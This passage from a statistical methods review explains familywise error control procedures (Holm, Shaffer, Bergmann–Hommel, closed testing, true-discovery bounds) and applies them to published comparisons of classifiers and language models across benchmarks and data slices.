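| Shaffer | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The familywise error rate is controlled for the same reason as in Holm's procedure. Every rejection before the first false one is correct, so the divisor up to that point is at least the number of true hypotheses.

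These divisors depend only on how many hypotheses the procedure has rejected. Shaffer also proposed a dynamic version, in which the divisors depend on which hypotheses were rejected. In 1988 Bergmann and Hommel carried out the whole closed test. Their procedure rejects a pair hypothesis if, in every exhaustive set that contains it, the smallest p-value is at most α divided by the size of the set. It rejects everything that Shaffer's procedure does and sometimes more, but the number of sets grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models have 115,974 exhaustive sets, which a computer can handle, and twenty have about 52 trillion.

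All three procedures use Bonferroni tests, so they are valid under any dependence between the pairs. García and Herrera warn against inserting Shaffer's fixed divisors into the procedures of Hochberg or Hommel, because the combination no longer controls the familywise error rate. For more power, an analyst can instead apply Simes tests to the exhaustive sets, if Simes' test is valid for those pairs.

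### Five classifiers on thirty data sets

Machine-learning researchers took up these methods to compare learning algorithms on many data sets. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) reviewed papers from five years of a leading conference, and found that only a few each year used even a Bonferroni correction. Demšar recommended ranking the k algorithms on each of N data sets and averaging the ranks. Friedman's test then checks whether the average ranks differ at all. If they do, Nemenyi's test declares two algorithms different when their average ranks differ by at least

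q × √[k(k + 1) / (6N)],

where q is 2.57 for four algorithms at the 5% level. The data sets play the part of items here. The test asks whether one algorithm tends to beat another across data sets, and it cannot show on which ones.

Demšar's example shows how weak Nemenyi's test can be. Friedman's test found a difference among four variants of a decision-tree algorithm on 14 data sets. Nemenyi's test required a gap of 1.25 ranks, but the largest gap was 1.18, so it detected no difference between any pair. When Demšar compared only the basic variant with the other three, Holm's procedure rejected two of the three hypotheses.

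García and Herrera responded with the more powerful procedures for all pairs. They compared five classifiers on 30 data sets: C4.5 (a decision tree), naive Bayes, 1-NN (which copies the label of the nearest example), CN2 (which learns rules) and a kernel method. At the 5% level, Nemenyi's test rejected 4 of the 10 pair hypotheses, Holm's procedure 5, Shaffer's 6, and Bergmann and Hommel's 8. The procedures disagree on four pairs:

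| Pair | p-value | Nemenyi, adjusted | Holm, adjusted | Shaffer, adjusted | Bergmann–Hommel, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN and kernel | 0.0080 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 1-NN and naive Bayes | 0.0101 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| C4.5 and CN2 | 0.0128 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Naive Bayes and CN2 | 0.0247 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.038 |

Shaffer's procedure stops at the comparison of C4.5 with CN2 because its p-value, 0.0128, is just above 0.05/4. The divisor is 4 because six rejections can, in general, leave as many as four pairs equal. These particular six cannot, because they include the rejection for C4.5 and 1-NN, and CN2 cannot equal both if they differ. At most three pairs can still be equal, and 0.0128 is below 0.05/3. Once that hypothesis is rejected, at most two pairs can be equal, and the next p-value, 0.0247, is just below 0.05/2. The last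 two pairs have p-values of 0.74 and 0.81, so they are not rejected.

García and Herrera strongly encourage using Shaffer's procedure because it is hardly more difficult than Holm's. They suggest Bergmann and Hommel's procedure when the differences are small.

### Should other models affect the verdict on a pair?

The p-values in that example come from average ranks, which depend on every algorithm in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue that this makes average ranks unsuitable for comparing pairs. In their first example, A scores 50 on ten data sets and 80 on another ten, and B does the reverse. When only A and B are compared, they are balanced and the p-value is 1. Benavoli and colleagues then add three algorithms that all fall between A and B on the first ten data sets. On the second ten, two of the three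 beat both A and B, and one loses to both. The average ranks of A and B become 2 and 3.5, and the test finds a significant difference between them, although their scores have not changed.

A developer could skew a comparison based on ranks by accident. Suppose a report includes a new model, several weaker variants of it and a competitor. On slices where the new model wins, the variants usually finish between it and the competitor, which widens the gap in ranks. On slices where the competitor wins, the variants finish below both, and the gap stays at one.

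Extra algorithms can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 data sets, a sign test, which counts only wins and losses between A and B, detected their difference 94% of the time. With three much better algorithms in the comparison, the mean-ranks test detected it 4.6% of the time. The extra algorithms didn't change the gap in ranks between A and B, but they made the variance in the test's formula five times as large.

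The same thing happens with real classifiers. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a more elaborate version of it on 54 data sets, adding two of five other classifiers each time. The mean-ranks test found a difference between the two versions with seven of the ten possible pairs of added classifiers. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses only the scores of the two versions being compared, so it gave p = 0.0002 every time.

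The variance formula for the mean-rank test also assumes that all the algorithms are equal. Benavoli and colleagues note that when one algorithm differs, the test does not guarantee control of the familywise error rate among the others that are equal. Closed testing needs each local test to be valid whatever is true outside its group, so mean-rank p-values are not a sound basis for it. This also weakens García and Herrera's eight rejections, but not the procedures themselves, which work with any valid p-values.

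Benavoli and colleagues recommend sign tests or Wilcoxon tests with a familywise correction. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) accept the objection to mean ranks but show that, even with these corrected tests, the result for two models can still depend on which others are compared. They compared time-series classifiers on 108 data sets using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. Replacing one weaker classifier with another made a previously non-significant difference between two stronger ones significant. They therefore propose a table of pairwise results that stay the same regardless of which other classifiers a study includes.

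Changing the list of models is a more serious problem for average ranks than for Holm's procedure, because it changes the average-rank evidence about a pair. Under Holm's procedure, the pair's p-value stays the same and only the threshold changes, because the number of ways to make a false claim has changed. Adding a model can never make a nonsignificant difference between an existing pair significant under Holm's procedure, although swapping one model for another can. Fixing the list before seeing any results prevents people from choosing models to get the result they want.

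Benavoli and colleagues' remedy can break a logical constraint that Shaffer's procedure and Bergmann and Hommel's both rely on, namely that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The constraint holds for average scores but can fail for hypotheses about wins or about the median difference. Suppose that A always scores slightly higher than C, and that B beats both on half the items and loses to both on the other half. By the standard of a sign test, A equals B and B equals C, but A does not equal C. McNemar's test avoids this problem because, for right-or-wrong answers to the same items, comparing wins is equivalent to comparing averages. For scores with partial credit, an analyst should either test the difference in averages, so that the constraint holds, or use Holm's procedure, which doesn't need it.

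### Six language models

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five had paired p-values below 0.05, and three survived both Bonferroni and Holm. Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed model, which estimates one standard error for all the pairs together. The thresholds for the five strongest pairs show what Shaffer's procedure adds:

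| Pair | p-value, paired | p-value, mixed model | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Shaffer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 and Mistral Instruct v0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 and Instruct v0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0050 |
| Mistral v0.1 and Yi-6B | 0.003 | 0.0034 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0050 |
| Mistral v0.1 and Qwen1.5 Chat | 0.009 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 |
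| Yi-6B Chat and Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0050 |

Mandujano Reyes presents the third pair as borderline because its mixed-model p-value narrowly misses Bonferroni's threshold. The p-value passes Holm's threshold, and Holm's correction requires no assumptions beyond Bonferroni's, so the doubt comes from using the less powerful correction. With the mixed-model p-values, Bonferroni rejects two hypotheses, Holm three and Shaffer four.

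The fourth rejection depends on the mixed model's standard error, which is 1.30 points for every pair. The paired standard error for Mistral and Qwen is 1.40, which gives a p-value of 0.009. The adjusted p-value is then 0.135 under Bonferroni, 0.108 under Holm, 0.090 under Shaffer, and 0.063 under Bergmann and Hommel. The logical constraints about halve the adjusted p-value, but even Bergmann and Hommel's procedure, the strongest of the four, does not reject.

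If the three pairs that remain significant with paired tests do differ, at most seven of the 15 pairs can be equal, so at least eight differ.

Mandujano Reyes advises running an overall test first and then corrected tests of the pairs. With four or more models, this is stricter than necessary if the correction still covers every pair. Six models, for example, form 15 pairs, but once the overall test has ruled out that all six models are equal, at most ten pairs can be equal. An analyst who plans this in advance can therefore start Shaffer's procedure at 0.05/10 instead of 0.05/15. However, if the overall test does not reject, no pair can be declared different.

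In a simulation of four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false positive among the six uncorrected pairwise tests 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests. The gap arises because some pairs have a model in common. Mandujano Reyes attributes it to the correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but the rate would be about 20% for any equal correlation, including zero.

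### How much power the procedures gain

Arawjo ran much larger simulations to choose the defaults for evalstats. They covered 3, 5, 10 and 20 conditions (such as models or prompts) tested on the same items, with 15 to 1,000 items. Arawjo compared eleven strategies, including no correction. Power here means the chance that the truly best condition differs significantly from every other one, which is a demanding standard: with 20 conditions, it takes 19 rejections. The averages for the main methods on simulated data were:

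| Method | Binary scores, FWER | Binary scores, power | Continuous scores, FWER | Continuous scores, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.019 | 0.364 |
| Bonferroni | 0.023 | 0.210 | 0.031 | 0.393 |
| Holm | 0.023 | 0.219 | 0.031 | 0.405 |
| Hochberg | 0.023 | 0.220 | 0.032 | 0.406 |
| Shaffer | 0.023 | 0.228 | 0.031 | 0.416 |
| Max-T, one step | 0.035 | 0.219 | 0.040 | 0.404 |
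| Romano–Wolf | 0.035 | 0.228 | 0.040 | 0.415 |
| Westfall–Young | 0.046 | 0.229 | 0.049 | 0.416 |

Romano–Wolf is a step-down max-T procedure that resamples the data to account for dependence between the pairwise comparisons. Shaffer's procedure ignores that dependence and uses only the logical relations among the hypotheses, but its power is within 0.1 percentage points of Romano–Wolf's. Both have about two points more power than Bonferroni. On five-point rating scales, power is similarly 0.382 for Bonferroni and 0.405 for both Shaffer and Romano–Wolf. Arawjo did not test Bergmann and Hommel's procedure.

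Nemenyi's test does worst, especially on binary scores. These produce many tied ranks, and the standard formula overstates the variance because it assumes there are no ties.

The error rates are less informative than the power figures because Arawjo measured them only when all conditions were equal. In that case, any rejection is an error, so Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer have identical error rates because they use the same threshold for the first rejection. The simulations therefore check only weak control. For Holm and Shaffer, proofs cover the cases where some conditions differ, provided the p-values are valid.

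Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, and Shaffer's procedure for fewer items or when a report needs the ordinary p-value for each pair. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer's procedure for binary scores if any condition has fewer than five of its rarer outcome, because resampling can then produce too many false positives. This will happen often with strong models, since a model that gets 97 of a slice's 100 items right has only three wrong answers. Arawjo advises against the Westfall–Young method, whose error rate reached 6.9% on binary scores with 50 items and which took about 40 times as long as Romano–Wolf.

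Average power gives little reason to prefer Romano–Wolf, even for larger samples. On real benchmark results with three or five models, its average power was 0.143, against 0.151 for Shaffer's procedure, and its error rate with ten items was 7.8%. The power averages include samples of fewer than 30 items, for which Arawjo does not recommend Romano–Wolf, and the published tables do not report power by sample size. Until those figures are available, Shaffer's procedure is the simpler choice for right-or-wrong scores.

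### Several models on many slices

When several models are compared on many slices, the logical constraints among pair hypotheses apply only within each slice. If A equals B on law and B equals C on biology, A and C may or may not be equal on either subject. Comparing five models on the 57 subjects of MMLU gives 570 pair hypotheses, and any exhaustive set for law can occur together with any exhaustive set for biology.

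Shaffer's fixed divisors barely improve on Holm's for such a family, because they allow for the worst case, in which all the rejections so far are on a few slices. The first rejection lowers the divisor from 570 to 566, against 569 for Holm, but after six rejections the two divisors are the same. The dynamic version does better because it adds up, slice by slice, how many pairs could still be equal. With three models, a slice counts as three until one of its pairs is rejected, and then as at most one. If one pair has been rejected on each of 20 of the 57 slices, the divisor is 37 × 3 + 20 = 131, against 151 for Holm.

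The analyst can also divide α equally among the slices and run a separate closed test on each. With 57 slices, each closed test runs at level 0.05/57, or 0.00088. The familywise error rate over all the slices is then at most 0.05, by Bonferroni's argument. For three models, the analyst tests the overall null hypothesis for each slice at 0.00088 and, where the test rejects, tests each of the three pairs at 0.00088. This is the same threshold as in a Bonferroni comparison of only two versions on 57 slices. In this simple form, large differences on one slice do not loosen the threshold for the others.

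The constraints also depend on which pairs are compared, because they arise only when the pairs form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. If a developer compares four candidates with one predecessor, any of the four hypotheses can be true while the others are false. Shaffer's procedure then has no constraints to exploit, but each slice has only four hypotheses instead of the ten needed to compare all five models with each other. The same applies to a chain of releases in which each is compared only with the one before. The pairs have to be fixed in advance. Which models are neighbours in a ranking depends on the results, so *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects for all 36 pairs of nine models when it tests the eight neighbouring pairs.

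With only two versions, each slice has one pair to compare, so there is no loop. Unless some slice pools others, Shaffer's procedure and Bergmann and Hommel's procedure therefore give exactly the same result as Holm's.

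## How large must a difference be to survive, and what has survived in published comparisons?

A difference survives if a procedure with familywise control rejects its slice hypothesis. How large it must be depends on the number of items in the slice, the share that are discordant, and the number of slices.

### The smallest difference that survives

Suppose a slice has n items and a share ψ of them is discordant. As in McNemar's test, these ψn items are fair coin tosses if the versions do not differ, so the number won by the new version minus the number won by the old one has a standard deviation of √(ψn). Dividing by n turns this into a difference in score, so the smallest difference that survives is about

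d = z × √(ψ/n),

where z is the critical z-score. It is 1.96 for an unadjusted test at 5% and 3.33 for Bonferroni with 57 slices.

*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) reports that MMLU has 14,042 test questions, which is an average of 246 per subject. If 10% of a subject's questions are discordant, √(ψ/n) is 2.0 points. The new version must lead by about 4.0 points on that subject to pass an unadjusted test and by 6.7 points to pass after Bonferroni correction.

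McNemar's exact test is a little stricter. With 25 discordant items, an unadjusted test requires a split of 18 to 7, a difference of 4.5 points. Bonferroni requires 22 to 3, or 7.7 points, because a split of 21 to 4 gives p = 0.00091, just above the threshold of 0.00088.

For a slice of 100 items, the formula gives a threshold of 6.2 points unadjusted and 10.5 points under Bonferroni. With ten discordant items, the largest possible difference is 10 points, which occurs when all ten favour the same version. The p-value is then 0.00195, so no difference in this slice can survive Bonferroni.

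| Items in the slice | 10% discordant, unadjusted | 10% discordant, Bonferroni | 25% discordant, unadjusted | 25% discordant, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | impossible | 9.8 | 16.6 |
| 246 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that two runs of Llama-3.1 8B on the same 25,282 items were discordant on 1.3% of them, purely because of numerical errors. Compressed copies of the model differed from the original on 4% to 13% of items. The discordant share was higher between new releases in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), which compares five pairs of successive open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its counts for MMLU-Pro imply shares of 17% to 29%. The 10% in the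 worked case may therefore be too low for a release of that kind. It is more realistic for strong models on easy benchmarks, since two versions that both score 90% can be discordant on at most 20% of the items.

The number of slices matters less than their size. Going from 10 slices to 100 of the same size raises Bonferroni's critical z-score by only 24%. But dividing MMLU into ten equal slices instead of 57 would lower the smallest surviving difference from 6.7 points to 2.4, mostly because each slice would have more items.

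Some studies are too small for any result to survive correction. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), one contrast improved six tasks and worsened none, which gives p = 0.031. Holm's correction for four contrasts raises this to 0.125. *Language Unalignability* (2026) tests 16 comparisons by flipping the signs of differences from nine models. Nine models give only 512 sign patterns, so the smallest possible Holm-adjusted p-value is 16 × 2/512 = 0.0625. A tenth model would have halved this minimum. The paper acknowledges the limit and reports estimates instead of claiming significance.

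### How many items a slice needs

If the true difference is exactly the smallest one that survives, sampling error will push the observed difference below the threshold about half the time. To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, a slice needs about

N = (z + 0.84)² × ψ / δ²

items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the general form, with the variance of the paired differences in place of ψ. The two are almost equal when δ is small.

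If 10% of items are discordant, detecting a true difference of 3 points takes about 870 items per slice without adjustment and 1,930 with a Bonferroni correction for 57 slices. With the correction, the 57 slices would need 110,000 items in total, almost eight times as many as MMLU has. If 25% of items are discordant, the requirements rise to 2,180 and 4,830 items per slice.

With 246 items, 10% of them discordant, a true 3-point improvement passes an unadjusted test 32% of the time and survives Bonferroni correction 3% of the time. If a release improved every MMLU subject by 3 points, about two of the 57 improvements would survive. Those two would also be exaggerated, because a measured improvement must be at least 6.7 points to survive, more than twice the true improvement.

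Kotawala checked the sample size formula on three real pairs of models. With the prescribed number of items, McNemar's test at 5% detected the difference in 80% to 83% of resampled data sets. A common shortcut is to multiply the figure for unpaired samples by one minus the correlation. With three of the five calculators and formulas that Kotawala compared, this gives half the right number of items. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 instead of 1,028.

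Using a paired test can offset the extra items that a multiple-testing correction requires. Across 40 comparisons of open models, Kotawala found that a paired test needed fewer items than an unpaired one by a median factor of 2.15. A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons raises the number of items needed by a factor of 2.11.

### What Holm and closed testing recover

Holm's threshold loosens only slowly at first. For 57 slices of 246 items with 10% discordant, the smallest surviving difference changes as follows:

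| Hypotheses already rejected | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest surviving difference, in points | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Holm's procedure gains much over Bonferroni only if most slices have changed a lot. If the slices are independent and each has a true difference of 8.4 points, which Bonferroni detects 80% of the time, Bonferroni would reject about 46 of the 57 hypotheses on average, and Holm's procedure about 54. If every true difference is 3 points, Holm's procedure rejects one or two hypotheses and its threshold hardly changes, so it helps little with small improvements even when they are widespread.

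Hommel's procedure can sometimes recover more, and it probably would have in the MMLU comparison in *evalci*.

### Nine models on MMLU

The case study in *evalci* took the MMLU scores of nine models, from Llama 3 8B at 69.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%, from a table in the Llama 3 paper. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: 1.3 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, 1.0 between Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and 0.8 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

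Holm's procedure did not reject these three hypotheses, even though it had already rejected the other 33 and so multiplied the smallest remaining p-value, about 0.022, by three rather than 36. A standard two-sample z-test on the published scores gives unadjusted p-values between 0.017 and 0.029 for the three gaps. Since the largest is below 0.05, the Hochberg and Hommel procedures would reject all three hypotheses if Simes' test is valid for these pairs.

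The study also had no item-level data, so for each model it built a list of 14,042 right and wrong answers that matched the published score, then compared the lists as unpaired samples. This effectively assumes that the models' answers are independent. For Llama 3 70B and Nemotron, independence would make 28% of the items discordant. Real models' answers are correlated, so the true share is almost certainly lower. At 15%, all three gaps would survive Holm. The paper calls its count of three an upper bound.

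Separately, the p-values could be too small if the scores came from different evaluation set-ups, because part of a one-point gap could then reflect the set-up. The source table does not show whether all the scores came from the same one.

### Forty leaderboard pairs

Kotawala asks whether a benchmark has enough items to detect a gap of the size it shows. The measure is the number of items available divided by the number needed for 80% power at the observed gap, and a pair is "resolved" if this ratio is at least one. Kotawala applied it to five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 40 pairs:

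| Observed gap | Pairs | Unresolved, unadjusted | Unresolved, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 40 | 11 | 14 |

An unresolved pair can still differ significantly. For a single pair, the ratio is the squared z-score on another scale, as Kotawala points out, and it reaches one at a z-score of 2.80, whereas significance requires only 1.96. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs, these thresholds rise to 4.07 and 3.23. The 14 unresolved pairs may therefore include some whose differences survive Bonferroni.

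Another of Kotawala's comparisons shows how the two standards differ. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours are unresolved, including one of 0.86 points with an exact p-value of 0.0078. Bonferroni for nine comparisons raises this p-value to 0.070, but Holm's procedure raises it only to 0.031 because it has already rejected five hypotheses. Six of the nine gaps therefore survive Holm if the pairs are treated as fixed in advance, although the ranking itself determines which models are neighbours.

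### Large effects in small samples

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found that large effects can survive correction with only 30 items. They placed a wrong claim in a model's own reasoning and measured how often the model explicitly rejected it. They then presented the same claim as a message from the user, a tool's output or a stored memory. They tested four versions of this change in each of 12 combinations of model and task type, giving 48 contrasts. Of these, 31 were significant before correction and 28 after Holm correction. Most of these 28 were increases in the rejection rate of 40 points or more.

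The p-values came from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the tasks and can give p-values that are too small when there are so few tasks. For Llama-3.3-70B on logic puzzles, presenting the claim as a tool's output raised the rejection rate from 0% to 26.7%, a change on eight of 30 tasks, all in the same direction. McNemar's exact test gives p = 2/2⁸ = 0.0078, whereas the bootstrap gave a value below 0.001.

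For 48 contrasts, Holm's first threshold is 0.00104, so a contrast can pass it only if at least 11 tasks change in the same direction. Only 25 of the 48 contrasts have a net increase of 11 tasks or more, and the others are too small to pass at a later step. With exact tests, at most 25 contrasts would therefore survive, in eight of the 12 combinations instead of the nine that Chen and colleagues report, which would not change their main finding.

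### Two versions compared on several slices

None of these studies compares two versions of one model slice by slice. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer, but none appears to control the familywise error rate across the slices. Some report enough counts for readers to control it themselves.

Sheng and Lu wanted to predict which answers an update would break, so they counted the items that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. They ran no significance tests on the changes in score. Together with the change in accuracy, their counts give the approximate McNemar p-value for each benchmark. For the update from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, with each benchmark as a slice, the results are:

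| Benchmark | Items | Gain, in points | Items only the old version got right | p-value | Holm, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | up to 5,000 | 7.5 | 180 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| GSM8K | up to 1,319 | 3.1 | 31 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3,000 | 2.1 | 365 | 0.028 | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 448 | 4.5 | 61 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| MBPP | up to 500 | 2.8 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| HumanEval | up to 164 | 1.2 | 15 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

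Qwen3 scored higher on all six benchmarks, but only the gains on the two mathematics benchmarks survive. The 3.1-point gain on GSM8K survives even though the larger 4.5-point gain on GPQA does not, because GSM8K has more items and a smaller share of them is discordant. Hommel's procedure gives the same two rejections.

Across all five updates and six benchmarks, the new version scored lower only once. Llama-3.1 scored 0.6 points below Llama-3 on MMLU-Pro, with a p-value of about 0.46.

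Kübler and colleagues have a more complete set of counts, for original models and compressed copies of them. Compression stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but may make it worse. They propose three tests of whether a copy is worse on at least one task: McNemar's test on all the items together, a test based on the largest standardised fall, and Fisher's test. They make no corrected claims about single tasks, but Holm's procedure can use their counts. For Llama-3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, it gives:

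| Task | Items | Discordant share | Fall, in points | p-value | Holm, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 18.9% | 4.0 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 10.3% | 1.5 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| IFEval | 541 | 14.6% | 3.9 | 0.024 | 0.095 |
| BBH | 5,761 | 13.3% | 0.4 | 0.39 | 1 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 7.6% | 0.6 | 0.53 | 1 |
| MUSR | 756 | 9.4% | 0.4 | 0.81 | 1 |

A 1.5-point drop on MMLU-Pro survives, but a 3.9-point drop on IFEval, a test of following instructions, does not. A developer who ranked the losses by size would put the IFEval drop first.

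The result for IFEval also depends on whether the test is one-sided. Kübler and colleagues use one-sided tests because they are looking only for losses. This halves the p-value to 0.012. The loss then survives Holm's correction, with an adjusted value of 0.048, but not Bonferroni's, with an adjusted value of 0.071. An analyst who chooses the one-sided test in advance cannot claim that the compressed copy improved on any task.

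Their test of the largest fall can support a claim about a single task, although they use it only as an overall test. It is the first step of a one-sided max-T procedure, so its p-value is also the adjusted p-value of the task with the largest standardised fall. For Llama-3.3 70B with 8-bit attention, that task is MMLU-Pro, where the score fell by 0.47 points. The adjusted p-value is 0.046, compared with 0.051 under Holm's procedure.

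For the 8B model with 8-bit weights, the only significant difference is on GPQA, where the discordant items split 17 to 4 against the compressed copy (adjusted p = 0.014). This result is less secure because many questions probably appear two or three times among the 1,192 items, a total that matches the combined size of GPQA's three nested question sets (546, 448 and 198 questions). The 21 discordant items may therefore come from fewer than 21 different questions, which would make the p-value too small.

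*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 on four MMLU-Pro subjects, with 500 questions each. Each model answered every question ten times, and a question counted as reliably changed if its success rate moved by more than measurement noise would explain. The paper concludes that Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. For each pair, a single chi-squared test found that the mix of improved, unchanged and worse questions differed between subjects (p < 0.001), but that test does not show which subject got worse.

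The reported ratios allow a rough check if reliably changed questions are treated as discordant items. In law, Qwen had 0.80 improved questions for each one that got worse. For that ratio to be significant even without correction, law would need about 310 reliably changed questions. All four subjects together had 560, so the claim about law is weak.

Llama's ratio in physics was 0.66. At that ratio, the difference is significant without adjustment if about 92 questions changed, and after a Bonferroni correction for four subjects if about 149 did. The paper gives two inconsistent totals, which imply an average of either 107 or 148 changed questions per subject. The loss in physics is therefore more credible than the one in law, but it might not survive the correction.

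Other studies apply a correction, but to a different family of tests. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) compares a base model with seven adapted versions. It applies a Holm correction to all 28 pairs of systems within each benchmark and training regime, but does not correct across benchmarks. For groups of languages, it counts how often each version beats the base model.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) tests each slice separately, but it compares personas that a model is told to adopt, not model versions. It ran 720 McNemar tests across four models and 18 MMLU subjects. Five differences were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction within each group of personas. If every test had a false positive rate of exactly 5%, chance alone would produce 36 significant results on average. Finding only five suggests that changing the persona altered few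 answers, leaving many tests with too few discordant items to reach significance.

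## What can be said about slices that do not survive one by one?

A release may improve many slices slightly without any single improvement surviving correction for multiple testing. Closed testing can still show that at least a certain number of these improvements are real. Goeman and Solari explained in 2011 how to get this number, the true-discovery bound, from the local tests the analyst has already run. The bound's confidence level holds for every group of slices at once, so the analyst can choose a group after seeing the results.

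### A lower bound for any group

Closed testing rejects a group if the local tests reject that group and every larger group that contains it. For any group R, let t(R) be the size of the largest group within R that closed testing does not reject, or 0 if it rejects them all. The true-discovery bound is

d(R) = |R| − t(R),

where |R| is the number of slices in R. With confidence 1 − α, the versions differ on at least d(R) of these slices.

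Take three slices with p-values of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.90, Simes local tests and α = 0.05:

| Group | Simes p-value | Local test rejects? | Closed testing rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.045 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 2 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 2, 3 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 1 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.90 | No | No |

Closed testing rejects no single slice, but it does reject the pair of slices 1 and 2. The largest unrejected group within that pair has one slice, so the lower bound on the number of changed slices is 2 − 1 = 1. Either slice could be unchanged, but not both. For all three slices, the bound is 3 − 2 = 1, and for slices 1 and 3 it is 0.

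The proof uses the same event as the proof of familywise control. Let T be the set of all unchanged slices. With probability at least 1 − α, the local test does not reject T, and closed testing then cannot reject any group within T. For any R, the unchanged slices in R form such a group, so t(R) is at least as large as their number, and d(R) is at most the number of slices in R that really differ. All the bounds and any claims about single slices are therefore correct together whenever the local test does not reject T, so reporting the bounds as well does not raise the probability of error above α. As *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* points out, the analyst can revise R as often as desired.

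The bounds add nothing if the closed test is consonant. With Holm's procedure, for example, d(R) is just the number of slices in R that survive.

For Simes tests, an analyst can find the bound without listing the groups. Let h be the size of the largest group that Simes' test does not reject, as in Hommel's algorithm. Then d(R) is the largest value, over u = 1, 2, …, |R|, of

(number of slices in R with p ≤ uα/h) − u + 1.

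To see why, suppose that v slices in R have p-values at or below uα/h. Any group within R that leaves out at most v − u slices still contains at least u of these v. Simes' test rejects every group of up to h slices that contains u of them, because the group's u-th smallest p-value is low enough, and it rejects every group of more than h slices. In the example, h is 2. For slices 1 and 2, v − u + 1 is 0 when u = 1 and 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 when u = 2.

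### Finding widespread small changes

Fisher's test is poor at identifying individual slices, but it can give much higher bounds on the number of false hypotheses if the slices are independent. Goeman and Solari take four p-values from an earlier paper: 0.051, 0.064, 0.097 and 0.108. None is significant even before correction, but closed testing with Fisher tests shows that at least two of the first three hypotheses are false.

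The gain can be large for model versions too. In the previous section's example of a true 3-point improvement on each of the 57 MMLU subjects, about two improvements would survive Bonferroni. With independent subjects and normal z-scores, closed testing typically gives a bound of about two with Simes tests and about 20 with Fisher tests. The Fisher bound exceeds 30 if the developer decides in advance to look only for improvements and uses one-sided tests. McNemar's exact test gives somewhat smaller bounds because it is conservative.

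Another of Goeman and Solari's examples concerns 16 possible side effects of a drug, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.50. Neither familywise control nor control of the false discovery rate, a milder standard, leads to any rejections. A researcher might notice that three of the effects with small p-values involve the digestive tract: diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting, and inflammation of the mouth. With Fisher tests, the bound for these three is one, so the drug has at least one such effect. For the ten smallest p-values, the bound is five. Goeman and Solari assume that the side effects are independent but admit that this is disputable, and Westfall notes that the analysis should correct for correlation. A developer who notices a pattern in, say, the slices that involve long documents could examine all of those slices in the same way, but only with a local test that is valid for them.

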